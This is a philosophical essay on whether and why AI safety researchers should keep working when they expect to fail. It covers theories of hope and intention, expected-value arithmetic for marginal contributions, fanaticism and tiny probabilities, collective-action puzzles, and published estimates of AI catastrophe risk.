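# Doing safety work when success is unlikely: the ethics of acting from care without hope

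## What it means to work for a goal without expecting to reach it

People often keep working for a goal they do not expect to reach. A doctor treats a patient who will probably die anyway, and resistance fighters take on an army they cannot beat. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, some researchers spend their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe they think will probably happen. Philosophers have long written about this kind of work, usually as part of a theory of hope or of courage. AI safety researchers started writing about it more recently, mostly on internet forums.

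*Fighting without hope*, a forum post by Akash, describes three characters who all put a lot of effort into their plans. Alice thinks her plan is 80% likely to work, and she feels good when she thinks about it. Bob gives his plan less than 10%, but he feels good too, because he knows the problem is extremely hard and is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking it on. Carol gives her plan the same odds as Bob gives his, but she feels bad about it. She is frustrated with herself, perhaps with her colleagues, and perhaps with her entire civilisation.

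Akash uses them to separate things that people tend to run together. *Epistemic hope* is the belief that one's effort has a good chance of succeeding. *Emotional hope* is feeling encouraged or energised about one's effort, whatever its odds. *Effort* is just the time, energy and resources that go in. Alice has both kinds of hope, Bob has only the emotional kind, and Carol has neither. (A fourth character is missing from the post: someone who thinks the plan will probably work and feels awful anyway. Most workplaces have one.)

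Akash thinks that mixing these up led some people to conclude that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had given up. Its leaders had announced terrible odds in a sombre tone, so readers inferred that both kinds of hope had gone and that the work must have stopped too. MIRI was still doing research, writing, outreach and mentoring. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, though, so they show that effort without hope makes sense as an idea, but not how many real people can live like Carol, or for how long.

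### Hope, despair and care

In everyday speech "hope" often means optimism, and in that sense Bob and Carol have none. Most philosophers use the word for something weaker. On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) traces through several versions, to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible but not certain. In J. P. Day's 1969 version, the hoper need only give the outcome "some degree of probability, however small". R. S. Downie, writing in 1963, excluded outcomes that are certain and outcomes that are merely logically possible, but he set no minimum probability either. So a patient who fully expects to die can still hope for a miraculous cure.

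By this standard Bob and Carol both hope, since each wants the plan to work and thinks it could. That sounds wrong about Carol, who feels hopeless. Critics of the standard account have similarly objected that two people can want the same thing and give it the same odds, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Several philosophers have responded by adding a third ingredient to desire and belief. In Akash's simpler terms, Bob and Carol share a forecast, but only Bob has emotional hope.

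Akash's "epistemic hope" is close to what philosophers call optimism, which is wanting an outcome and thinking it more likely than not. Pessimism is expecting a bad outcome, as Bob and Carol both do, and it doesn't include a decision to stop. Despair is giving up, in feeling or in action, on an outcome one still wants. Someone who no longer wants the outcome has lost interest rather than despaired. Carol has despaired in feeling but not in action. People can also do the opposite, staying cheerful about a cause for years after they have quietly stopped doing anything for it.

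Akash first says that Carol goes on because "she just does", and then guesses at her reasons. She may think that fighting is dignified, or she may distrust her own forecast. She may continue out of habit, to impress her friends, or because she sees herself as someone who tries. Perhaps nothing else she could do seems any better, or perhaps there is something she wants to protect.

These are very different motives, and only the last is plainly a case of care. To care about someone or something, in the ordinary sense, is to be concerned for them for their own sake. A woman who sits with her dying father every evening does not expect to save him, and it would be odd to ask her what chance of recovery justifies the visits. The doctors' news gave her reason to stop hoping he would recover, but no reason to stop caring, because her care is for him rather than for an outcome.

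Thomas Aquinas also saw that love, unlike hope, does not depend on an uncertain future. He held that people can hope only while they do not know whether they are blessed or damned, but that their love can persist after they learn their fate. The parallel with Carol is loose. Aquinas meant the love of God, and the blessed, unlike Carol, stop hoping because they already have what they hoped for.

Care gives Carol a reason to want the world to survive and to do what she can for it, but not a reason to think her current plan is the right one. Someone who really cared about the outcome would drop a useless plan sooner than someone working from habit.

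### The odds of success and the difference one person makes

The percentages in Akash's post are about plans, and it is easy to slide from there to the fate of the world. These are separate quantities. There is the chance that the whole effort succeeds, for example that humanity gets through the arrival of very powerful AI. And there is the marginal difference, meaning how much one person's or project's work changes that chance:

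marginal difference = (chance of success with the work) − (chance of success without it)

Suppose Carol thinks that humanity has a 5% chance, and that her project raises it to 5.01%. Her colleague thinks that humanity has a 90% chance, but his project would change nothing. He is more optimistic than Carol, but he has less reason to work on his project than she has to work on hers.

A plan's marginal difference depends partly on its chance of working. If Carol's plan has an 8% chance of working and would add half a percentage point to humanity's chances if it did, then on average it adds 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 percentage points. This assumes that the plan does no damage if it fails. Akash gives the same caveat about careers, since one with a small chance of reducing the risk may have an equally small chance of increasing it. Its expected effect could then be zero or negative.

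Rounding can hide such gains. Akash quotes the claim in "Death with Dignity", a well-known and very bleak post from MIRI, that doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%". If the true chance is 0.2%, doubling it gives 0.4%. Both figures round to zero, but the gain of 0.2 points is five times what Carol's plan achieved in the last example. The gain disappears only if the chance is exactly zero and stays there whatever anyone does, in which case the standard account rules out hope as well.

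Someone can therefore be in Carol's position without being gloomy about the world. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% expects things to turn out fine, but may still think her own project will almost certainly not matter. Her problem is that she feels superfluous, while a colleague who puts the risk at 95% is defending what looks like a lost cause. Both work with little epistemic hope about their own effort.

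### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that such companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems act in line with human values, publicly supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

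Some of Hubinger's peers give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is the death of literally everyone. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, above 95% and Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, below 0.01%.

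Surveys reach a wider group than these people, whom journalists call, and the typical estimate of the risk is lower. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. As the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles for what appears to be the same survey: a quarter of the researchers were at 1% or below, and a quarter were at 25%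 or above. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Professional forecasters are even less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 2.4%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the experts' median for 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

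Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 10–25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to him a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim. Survey results depend just as much on what counts as a catastrophe. An MIT-led study, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that threshold by 2030. For the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their far deadlier event a 0.3% chance.

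Definitions do not account for all of it, though, and some critics think the numbers are worth very little. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike most forecasts officials see, these probabilities do not come from a validated model or method, so a figure such as 10% makes a vague fear look like a measurement. Hinton partly agrees, telling CNN that anyone who offers such a probability, presumably himself included, is "just making a wild guess". This gives Carol reason to treat her forecast as tentative, but not to replace it with a cheerful one. A commenter on Akash's post made a similar point, saying that his model of the world might give success less than a 1% chance, but that he has little confidence in the model and finds that uncertainty "sort of hope-adjacent".

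Most of these estimates are well under 50%, so people who expect an AI catastrophe are a minority even among those who worry about one. They may be wrong, and if so someone should try to change their minds, but until that works they have to decide how to act on the forecast they have. The same is true of anyone who thinks their own effort is unlikely to succeed, in AI or elsewhere.

### Three questions about Carol

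A safety researcher who doesn't expect to succeed can use decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, to check whether continuing fits her own beliefs and values. But she would need to know how much difference her own work would make, and nobody has a good way of measuring that. Philosophers of hope study a related question that data can't settle, which is whether a person can commit to a goal at all while believing that she will fail.

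Calling Carol's persistence good could mean that it is admirable or that morality requires it, and people admire many things they would never demand. Virtue ethicists start from the character of the person who acts, and care ethicists from relationships, need and dependence. Both can judge Carol without a precise forecast, so neither can tell her whether her work is doing any good. Judging her is harder if her employer builds the technology she fears, because she may then be complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that others mainly commit. Some people have stayed in AI companies for the sake of safety, and others have left for the same reason. Their accounts are useful evidence of what moved them, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise.

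**Can she keep it up?** This question is mostly empirical. Testimony shows that some people do work like Bob or Carol, and what they tell themselves while they do it, but those who quit are less likely to have written about it. The best way to establish a cause is an experiment that raises or lowers people's hope and measures whether their effort changes, though nobody can run one for ten years with human survival at stake. Surveys can count how many people in a line of work report burnout, which is exhaustion, detachment from the job and a sense of being ineffective, brought on by lasting stress. But a single survey can't show whether losing hope led to the burnout or resulted from it.

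## Expected value: when a small chance is worth working for

Decision theorists usually compare risky options by their *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If Carol does this for her research, humanity's overall chance of survival does not affect the comparison.

Suppose her work raises that chance from 5% to 5.0001%. The gain is 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so counting only them:

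0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives

Now suppose that humanity's chance is 51% and her work raises it to 51.0001%. The answer is still 8,000. Humanity has the first 5% or 51% whether or not Carol goes to work, so it cancels out when she compares working with staying at home. (She won't save exactly 8,000 people. She will almost certainly save nobody, and there is a one in a million chance that she saves everybody.)

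The expected number of lives saved depends on how many percentage points are added to the chance of success. An increase from 5% can seem to matter more than the same increase from 51%, because it is about ten times as large as a share of the existing chance. Some donors make a similar mistake. The Life You Can Save's *Making a Difference 101* describes people who pick a small problem over a huge one because their contribution looks larger relative to the problem, even if it does less good there. Some AI safety researchers measure progress in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which also gives more weight to gains made when success is unlikely.

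### When low odds do matter

That example gave Carol the same gain in both worlds. Often, though, whatever makes the odds bad also changes how much she can add.

Suppose a plan for safe AI has five parts. Researchers must find a test for dangerous systems, companies must use it, governments must enforce it, rival countries must go along, and nobody may steal the systems in the meantime. If each part has an independent 50% chance, the plan succeeds 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time. Carol works on the test and raises its chance to 60%, so the plan's chance rises by

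0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00625, or 0.625 percentage points

If the other four parts have only a 20% chance each, the same improvement adds 0.1 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00016, or 0.016 percentage points. That is about a fortieth as much, because a better test does little good if nobody uses it.

Carol might then do more good by moving to the weakest part. If one part has a 20% chance of success and the other four have 50% each, adding ten percentage points to the weak part raises the whole plan's chance by 0.625 points, while adding ten to a strong part raises it by only 0.25. But the weak part may be weak because nobody can improve it.

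The result reverses if the five things are separate plans and only one has to work. When the other four have a 50% chance each, raising Carol's plan from 50% to 60% again adds 0.625 points, since her plan matters only if all the others fail. When the others have a 20% chance each, they all fail 41% of the time, and her improvement adds 4.1 points. Here, being pessimistic about everyone else's work gives her more reason to do her own. So besides knowing that the odds are terrible, Carol needs to know whether success requires all five things or any one of them.

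The parts of a real plan tend to succeed or fail together, since a government that takes AI seriously will probably both fund the research and enforce the rules. Multiplying the parts' chances therefore makes the whole plan look less likely to work than it is. There is also a limit on how much one person can contribute, because nobody can raise the chance of success by more than the total chance once their work is done. If humanity's chance is one in a trillion even with Carol's help, she adds at most one in a trillion, but this limit hardly affects her if the chance is 5%.

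### The risk of doing harm

Carol might also make things worse. Safety research can speed up AI development, for instance, and a false alarm can make people ignore the next warning. Suppose her work helps with probability 60% and does equal harm with probability 40%. Then she saves

0.6 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000 = 1,600 expected lives

At a 60% chance of helping rather than harming, she has lost four-fifths of the expected value, though she is no more pessimistic about the world. At 50% the expected value is zero, and at 45% her work loses 800 lives in expectation. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, her work loses 1,600 lives in expectation even at 60%, and she needs a two in three chance of helping just to break even.

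This should probably worry Carol more than humanity's 5%. Hardly anyone can tell a 60% chance of helping from a 45% chance when the effects are years away and depend on what other people do with the research. She may do better with a smaller project that she is more confident would help. A project with half the impact but a 95% chance of helping is worth 0.95 × 4,000 − 0.05 × 4,000 = 3,600 expected lives, more than twice as much as the original.

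### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value implies that a large enough prize makes up for any chance of winning it, however small, which many people find absurd. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks a passer-by for a little money and promises to repay it, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But as the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the chance that the stranger is telling the truth isn't quite zero, and if it's too small to justify paying, the stranger can promise more days.

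*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) presents the problem as a moral choice. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives that would not exist without this donation. It therefore has the higher expected value, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but defends *fanaticism*, the view that for any good outcome and any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than having the good outcome for certain.

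The defence is partly that the alternatives are worse, and partly that people's intuitions about small probabilities are bad. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, since doing so means refusing trades that look sensible. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 swaps and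 dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

Anyone who wants to stop the devil has to refuse a swap at some point, giving up a vastly larger prize to avoid a slight extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid. They call accepting every swap reckless, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. The only other option is to deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. They find timidity and recklessness both implausible, and they aren't inclined to accept the third option either.

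The most natural way to be timid is to say there's a ceiling on how good things can get. But then the value of saving one more life depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, so a donor might have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson thinks this is harder to believe than fanaticism. Russell (2021) criticised arguments of this sort in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson replied in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that their premises can be defended.

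Infinite value also raises a problem for fanatics. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that they must prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good. Since nobody can rule such chances out, fanatics should spend their time pursuing them. To be consistent, they might have to leave AI safety to pursue the possibility of infinite value from positronium.

Bradley Monton's answer, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, is to round very small probabilities down to zero, however large the prize. This requires a threshold. In the eighteenth century Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but allows that different people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

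Ignoring chances below some threshold has strange consequences, wherever the threshold is set. A free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning becomes worth no more than a blank piece of paper. People can also end up ignoring a large risk if they divide it finely enough, since the chance of a deadly pandemic between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is minute, and so is the chance for every other hour of the century. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that a trader can exploit people who discount small chances by offering them a series of deals that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off.

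### Is safety work like paying the mugger?

Most people who work on AI safety don't think the danger is remote, and nobody in this dispute wants to ignore a chance of disaster as high as one in a hundred. But the difference that one worker makes may be tiny. Carol's one in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so they would have her ignore it, but it is two billion times Monton's threshold.

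Buffon's threshold looks far too high for ordinary safety work. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, uses airliners as an example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and far fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Airlines still fit a second engine and train pilots for a failure that most of them will never see, and passengers don't consider this a case of Pascal's mugging. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* uses an even smaller probability. Only about one short drive in a hundred million ends in a bad crash, yet it still makes sense to wear a seatbelt.

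But airlines have good records of engine failures, and Carol has no similar evidence. A commenter on the forum post suggests that this is the real difference between the mugger and the airline. On this view, a one in a trillion chance can be worth acting on if it comes from a tested model of asteroid orbits, but a probability that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and the bigger the claimed benefit, the more sceptical one should be. The reply was that it's better to lower a doubtful estimate and use the result than to throw the estimate out. That seems right, but it doesn't help Carol much, because she would also have to guess how far to lower her one in a million.

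Speyer also applies the mugging objection to pessimists. If humanity's chance of survival is minute, then working for it because the future could be wonderful is itself pursuing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. This follows from the hard limit on what anyone can add to that chance. The objection applies to people who put survival at one in a billion, but not to those who put it at 5%, or even 0.2%, unless their own contribution is tiny for some other reason.

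### When many people share one small chance

One such reason is the number of people involved. If a thousand researchers together raise humanity's chance by one percentage point, their average contribution is only one in 100,000. With a hundred thousand researchers, it would be one in ten million. A researcher who ignores tiny chances could ignore their own contribution, even though the effort as a whole is plainly worthwhile.

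Kosonen answers this with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. If every operator treats a tiny chance as zero and wants to avoid the small sacrifice of firing, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. People who discount small chances can avoid this outcome by considering the group's chance of success instead of their own, but then they can't dismiss AI safety work, because the group's chance there isn't tiny.

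A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, doubts that a utilitarian can use this escape. Carol controls only her own choices, so the commenter asks why she should care about a probability that depends on everyone else's. This is a fair objection to the escape, but it doesn't make letting the asteroid hit sensible.

Someone who simply adds up expected value can more easily justify acting on a small chance. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and reorders whenever another 25 are sold. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens the farm raises, but one in every 25 triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. That averages one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered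 them one at a time. Similarly, if a company will delay a dangerous product once 100 employees have objected, an employee who can't tell how many others will object may have a small chance of causing the delay.

But people can often tell how close they are to a trigger. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan's use of averages. The worry, as *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains it, is that a supply chain may contain buffers, so a shopper who knows how it works can be confident that the next trigger is far away. The shopper's chance of making a difference is then much lower than 1 in 25. An employee who knows that only a dozen colleagues would ever object is in the same position.

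Richard Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that we should compare the number of people needed to reach the threshold with the number who would be willing to act if morality required it. If 100 must object and only a dozen would, the dozen are powerless as a group, so it's no surprise that each of them is powerless too. If 300 would, nobody has good grounds to be so sure that one more objection won't matter. This resolves the paradox, but Carol may still be one of the dozen, in which case her objection would make no difference.

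For human survival, there's another reason the contributions can't all be worth nothing. If the thousand researchers join one at a time and humanity's chance rises by one percentage point in total, their individual contributions must add up to that point, though some may be negative. Carol needs to know how much she would add, given everyone who is already there. If the early researchers took the most useful problems, her contribution will be smaller than the average.

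Some group efforts don't seem to have a trigger at all. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared among ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel. Yet if everyone reasons that their pint is useless, the men get nothing. Kagan's crates example doesn't resolve this case, and Kagan agrees that cases like it need a more complicated answer.

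Nefsky doesn't think it's enough to tell people to take part for the sake of taking part. If the point of pouring a pint into the cart is to express solidarity, a person could keep the water and hold up a banner. The pint has to be useful to the men in some way. Her proposal, summarised in *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky 2016), is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Roughly, a pint helps if it's still uncertain whether the men will get relief and they might go without because too few people poured. It doesn't help if the cart is already full.

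*What Is the Point of Helping?*, another philosopher's reply, raises the question of why calling the pint a help gives anyone a reason to pour it, if the men will suffer exactly as much without it. The answer isn't obvious. Carol can mostly avoid this dispute, because humanity either survives or doesn't, and a small change in the probability of survival is a real difference even if nobody can feel it. Nefsky's view also wouldn't justify a superfluous project, because a superfluous contribution doesn't help in her sense.

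### When to do something else

A positive expected value isn't enough to make a project worth doing, because the same time or money might do more good elsewhere. Kosonen compares two ways of giving away $10,000. Giving it to buy malaria nets saves about 2.5 lives. For AI safety, *Summary* reports Kosonen's cautious estimate that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. At that rate, $10,000 cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which saves an expected 0.8 lives among the 8 billion people now alive, fewer than the nets save. But the estimate assumes that AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the risk is 5% and everything else is the same, the $10,000 saves an expected 40 lives, far more than the nets.

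Counting future people also favours safety. Even on the cautious figures, Kosonen calculates that humanity would have to last only 265 years for safety to beat the nets. But pessimists can expect an enormous future only if they think the danger will pass. If the risk of extinction stays at 50% in every century, people who get humanity through this one can expect it to complete only one more on average, compared with nine if the risk is 10%.

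Carol faces the same choice with her career. Suppose she could take a better-paid job and give away $50,000 a year for 30 years. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for every $3,710 it receives, so her $1.5 million would save about 400 children. If her safety career would save 1,600 lives in expectation, she should stay. If she has overestimated her marginal difference by a factor of ten, perhaps because someone almost as good would have taken her place, it would save only 160 and she should leave. But her estimate is mostly guesswork, while GiveWell's is based on research, so even a fourfold advantage may not be enough reason to stay.

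## Whether commitment needs hope or belief in success

Even if the arithmetic supports doing Carol's research, it isn't obvious that she can commit to it. Some philosophers think people can commit only to what they believe they will achieve, and others think commitment requires at least some hope. Carol expects to fail and feels terrible about it, so her case is difficult for both views.

### Intending to succeed and intending to try

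Marušić and Schwenkler take the strictest view in *Intending is Believing*, arguing that to intend to do something is simply to believe, from reasoning about what to do, that one will do it. On this view Carol can intend to run an experiment tomorrow, because she expects to run it, but she can't intend to prevent an AI catastrophe, because she thinks it will probably happen anyway.

Less strict philosophers also think very long odds rule out intention. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, few of them would say that someone with a one in a million chance of winning today's lottery intends to win it, however much they want the money. People who buy tickets intend to buy them and hope to win.

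But the odds can't be the whole problem. Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He isn't confident that the tenth will be legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally, not by luck. Unlike the lottery player, who can't affect the draw, he can improve his chances by pressing harder. Carol is more like him, provided that her research has some influence on what happens.

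Richard Holton asks for less belief than Marušić and Schwenkler do. According to *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of Holton's book of that name, he argues that intending requires at most a partial belief that one will succeed. Roughly, someone with a partial belief treats both success and failure as live possibilities. Holton also thinks that intentions themselves can be partial. A man with overdue library books packs the books and his laptop, so that he can either return the books or renew them online. He partly intends to do each, because he has the other plan as well. (One could also just say that he fully intends to pack both and deal with the books somehow.)

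An intention is partial when the person also has another plan, which is different from having poor odds of success. Carol has a partial intention if she develops a test for dangerous AI while also campaigning for a law that would make the test less necessary. If the test is her only plan, she fully intends it, even if she gives it an 8% chance of success.

Saying that Carol intends to try leaves open why she is trying. She may want to prevent the catastrophe, or she may want to be able to say later that she tried. If she wants to prevent it, she picks experiments by whether they would help and drops methods that don't work. She then behaves much like a person who intends to succeed, so it hardly matters whether we say she intends to try or to succeed. If she wants to be able to say she tried, she can keep running the same useless experiment for years.

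Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, think the first kind of trying is enough for commitment. Their example is a student who turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country to start a PhD on a small stipend. She isn't sure she will finish, but she is fully committed. They say she must at least believe that success is possible, and Carol does believe that.

### What the standard account of hope leaves out

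If commitment doesn't require belief in success, it might still require hope. On the standard account, Carol already has hope. Adrienne Martin's example of two cancer patients shows why this account attributes hope too readily. Alan and Bess both join an early drug trial that has less than a 1% chance of curing them, and both want a cure equally strongly. Bess says that the small chance keeps her going. Alan says that he hopes for a cure too, but he keeps pointing out how unlikely it is and has joined mainly to help future patients. *Hope and Agency* adds a third patient, Chris, who hears the same odds and despairs, yet the standard account treats all three alike.

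Ariel Meirav thinks that whether people have hope depends on how they see the forces they don't control. Suppose two sailors give themselves the same chance of surviving a voyage, but one thinks the gods are on her side and the other thinks they are against him or don't care. On this view, only the first has hope. Milona, in *Finding Hope*, and Martin aren't convinced. A person looking for work can have a supportive family and good social programmes and still despair. Someone else can hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system will produce a decent result, while seeing everyone in it as an obstacle. Many people who campaign for AI regulation would recognise the second case.

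### Acting as if the odds were better

In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Pettit (2004) starts from advice for people renovating a house. If the builder quotes $100,000, they should plan as if the bill will be $110,000. They don't have to believe that figure or change their plans every time the price of timber falls. Pettit thinks the more substantial form of hope works the same way, except that the hoper acts as if something good were going to happen, or at least had a good chance.

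Many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they stop trying, which lowers their chance further. Acting as if the odds were better protects them against losing heart, so they can keep the 10% chance they really have. Pettit calls this *cognitive resolve* and denies that it involves self-deception, because people can openly admit that they are doing it and why.

But Pettit's hope, unlike the builder's advice, isn't cautious. A family that budgets too much for its kitchen has $10,000 left over. Morton and Paul use a ladder as a comparison. It makes sense to treat a ladder as unsafe when it's probably fine, but someone who spends years on a goal they believe is hopeless is more like someone climbing a ladder they believe is broken. Morton and Paul also dislike what they call keeping "two sets of books", with one estimate for believing and another for acting.

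For a safety researcher, the risk of acting as if the odds were better depends on what she does differently. It might get her to her desk in the morning, which is harmless. It might also lead her to skip the backup plan, or to let a company release a system because she is treating her own safety method as if it worked. Pettit's proposal is much more attractive if she applies it to her effort and uses her real estimate to decide what is safe.

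*Hope and Agency* raises the further problem that people can't just decide to hope. People in love can find themselves hoping without having chosen to, and unable to stop, while listing good reasons for hope often doesn't help a person who has none. Pettit could answer that people can still decide how to act, and the feeling may follow. If it doesn't, the person behaves like Bess but feels like Chris, and it's odd to say that she is full of hope.

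None of this makes Carol irrational. Pettit recommends cognitive resolve for people whose low confidence threatens to stop them, and Carol hasn't stopped. She would need it only if her pessimism began to harm her work.

### Good enough odds, or the right kind of desire

On Martin's account, people can hope without acting as if the odds were different. As Milona summarises Martin's view, Bess wants a cure, thinks it possible, and regards the odds as good enough to treat that desire as a reason. She then takes the desire, and what would be good about being cured, as sufficient reason to plan for a life after cancer, imagine it, and look forward to it. Alan agrees with Bess about the medical facts, including the odds, but doesn't think the odds justify all that.

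Carol fits this account quite well. She treats the chance of success as high enough to justify the work but too low to feel cheerful about. Martin would say she lacks hope in the fullest sense, but a person can reasonably plan around a chance of success without taking comfort in it.

Milona thinks that both Pettit and Martin confuse having a hope with approving of it. A motor racing fan who hopes to see a crash may know that crashes are terrible and be ashamed of himself, but he doesn't hope for one any less just because he disapproves. Similarly, people who are afraid of flying don't become less afraid by deciding to get on the plane.

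Milona's own account returns to desire and belief, and adds that the belief must shape the desire. Cynthia wants a slice of pie after dinner and assumes she'll get one. Then she hears that the restaurant often runs out, and she starts trying to catch the waiter's eye. Her belief that she might or might not get the pie now affects what she does and notices, so she hopes for it. A person in despair may still desire success and believe it is possible, but the belief no longer shapes the desire, which has become a mere wish. Alan may be in this position if the thought that he won't be cured is what shapes his desire.

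On this account, a deep hope doesn't have to be cheerful, or even noticeable most of the time. Milona's example is a woman who hopes to work in a big-city art museum. She rarely thinks about this hope, but when a job comes up, it takes over her life. He calls such hopes patient, and argues that people can have a patient hope for racial justice while they grieve over injustice and don't expect it to end. Their hope shows in their readiness to act when an opportunity appears, and in the smaller hopes it produces, such as a hope for fairer voting rules.

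So Carol may have hope, though neither of Akash's kinds. Asking how she would respond to a new opportunity seems a better test than asking how she feels. Suppose a government unexpectedly became willing to pass a strict AI law. If she would notice and stop her experiment to help, the possibility of success still guides her. If she would carry on with the same experiment, her desire has probably become a wish and she is working out of habit.

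Milona also warns that hope makes people prone to wishful thinking, though he says he knows of no data on whether it does. Seneca wanted to get rid of hope altogether. In a letter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares hope and fear to a prisoner and the escort handcuffed to him, since both belong to a mind anxious about the future. Carol, however, is still afraid after losing hope.

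### When a committed person may discount bad news

Psychologists use the word *grit* for the capacity to persevere with a difficult long-term goal through setbacks. Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because they lose confidence rather than because they give in to temptation, so grit takes more than willpower. An aspiring novelist may have plenty of willpower but give up after many rejections because she has come to believe that more effort won't work. To have grit, she must be slower to draw that conclusion, and it's hard to see how this could be rational if the rejections are real evidence.

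Morton and Paul argue that evidence about a distant goal rarely supports only one conclusion. One reasonable person may decide after five rejections that a book will never sell, while another waits for fifteen. If both standards are acceptable as ways of reaching the truth, a person may use the one that suits her practical life better. People who lose confidence at every setback can rarely finish anything difficult. So once someone has committed to a goal, she may demand stronger evidence than an outsider would before concluding that she will fail.

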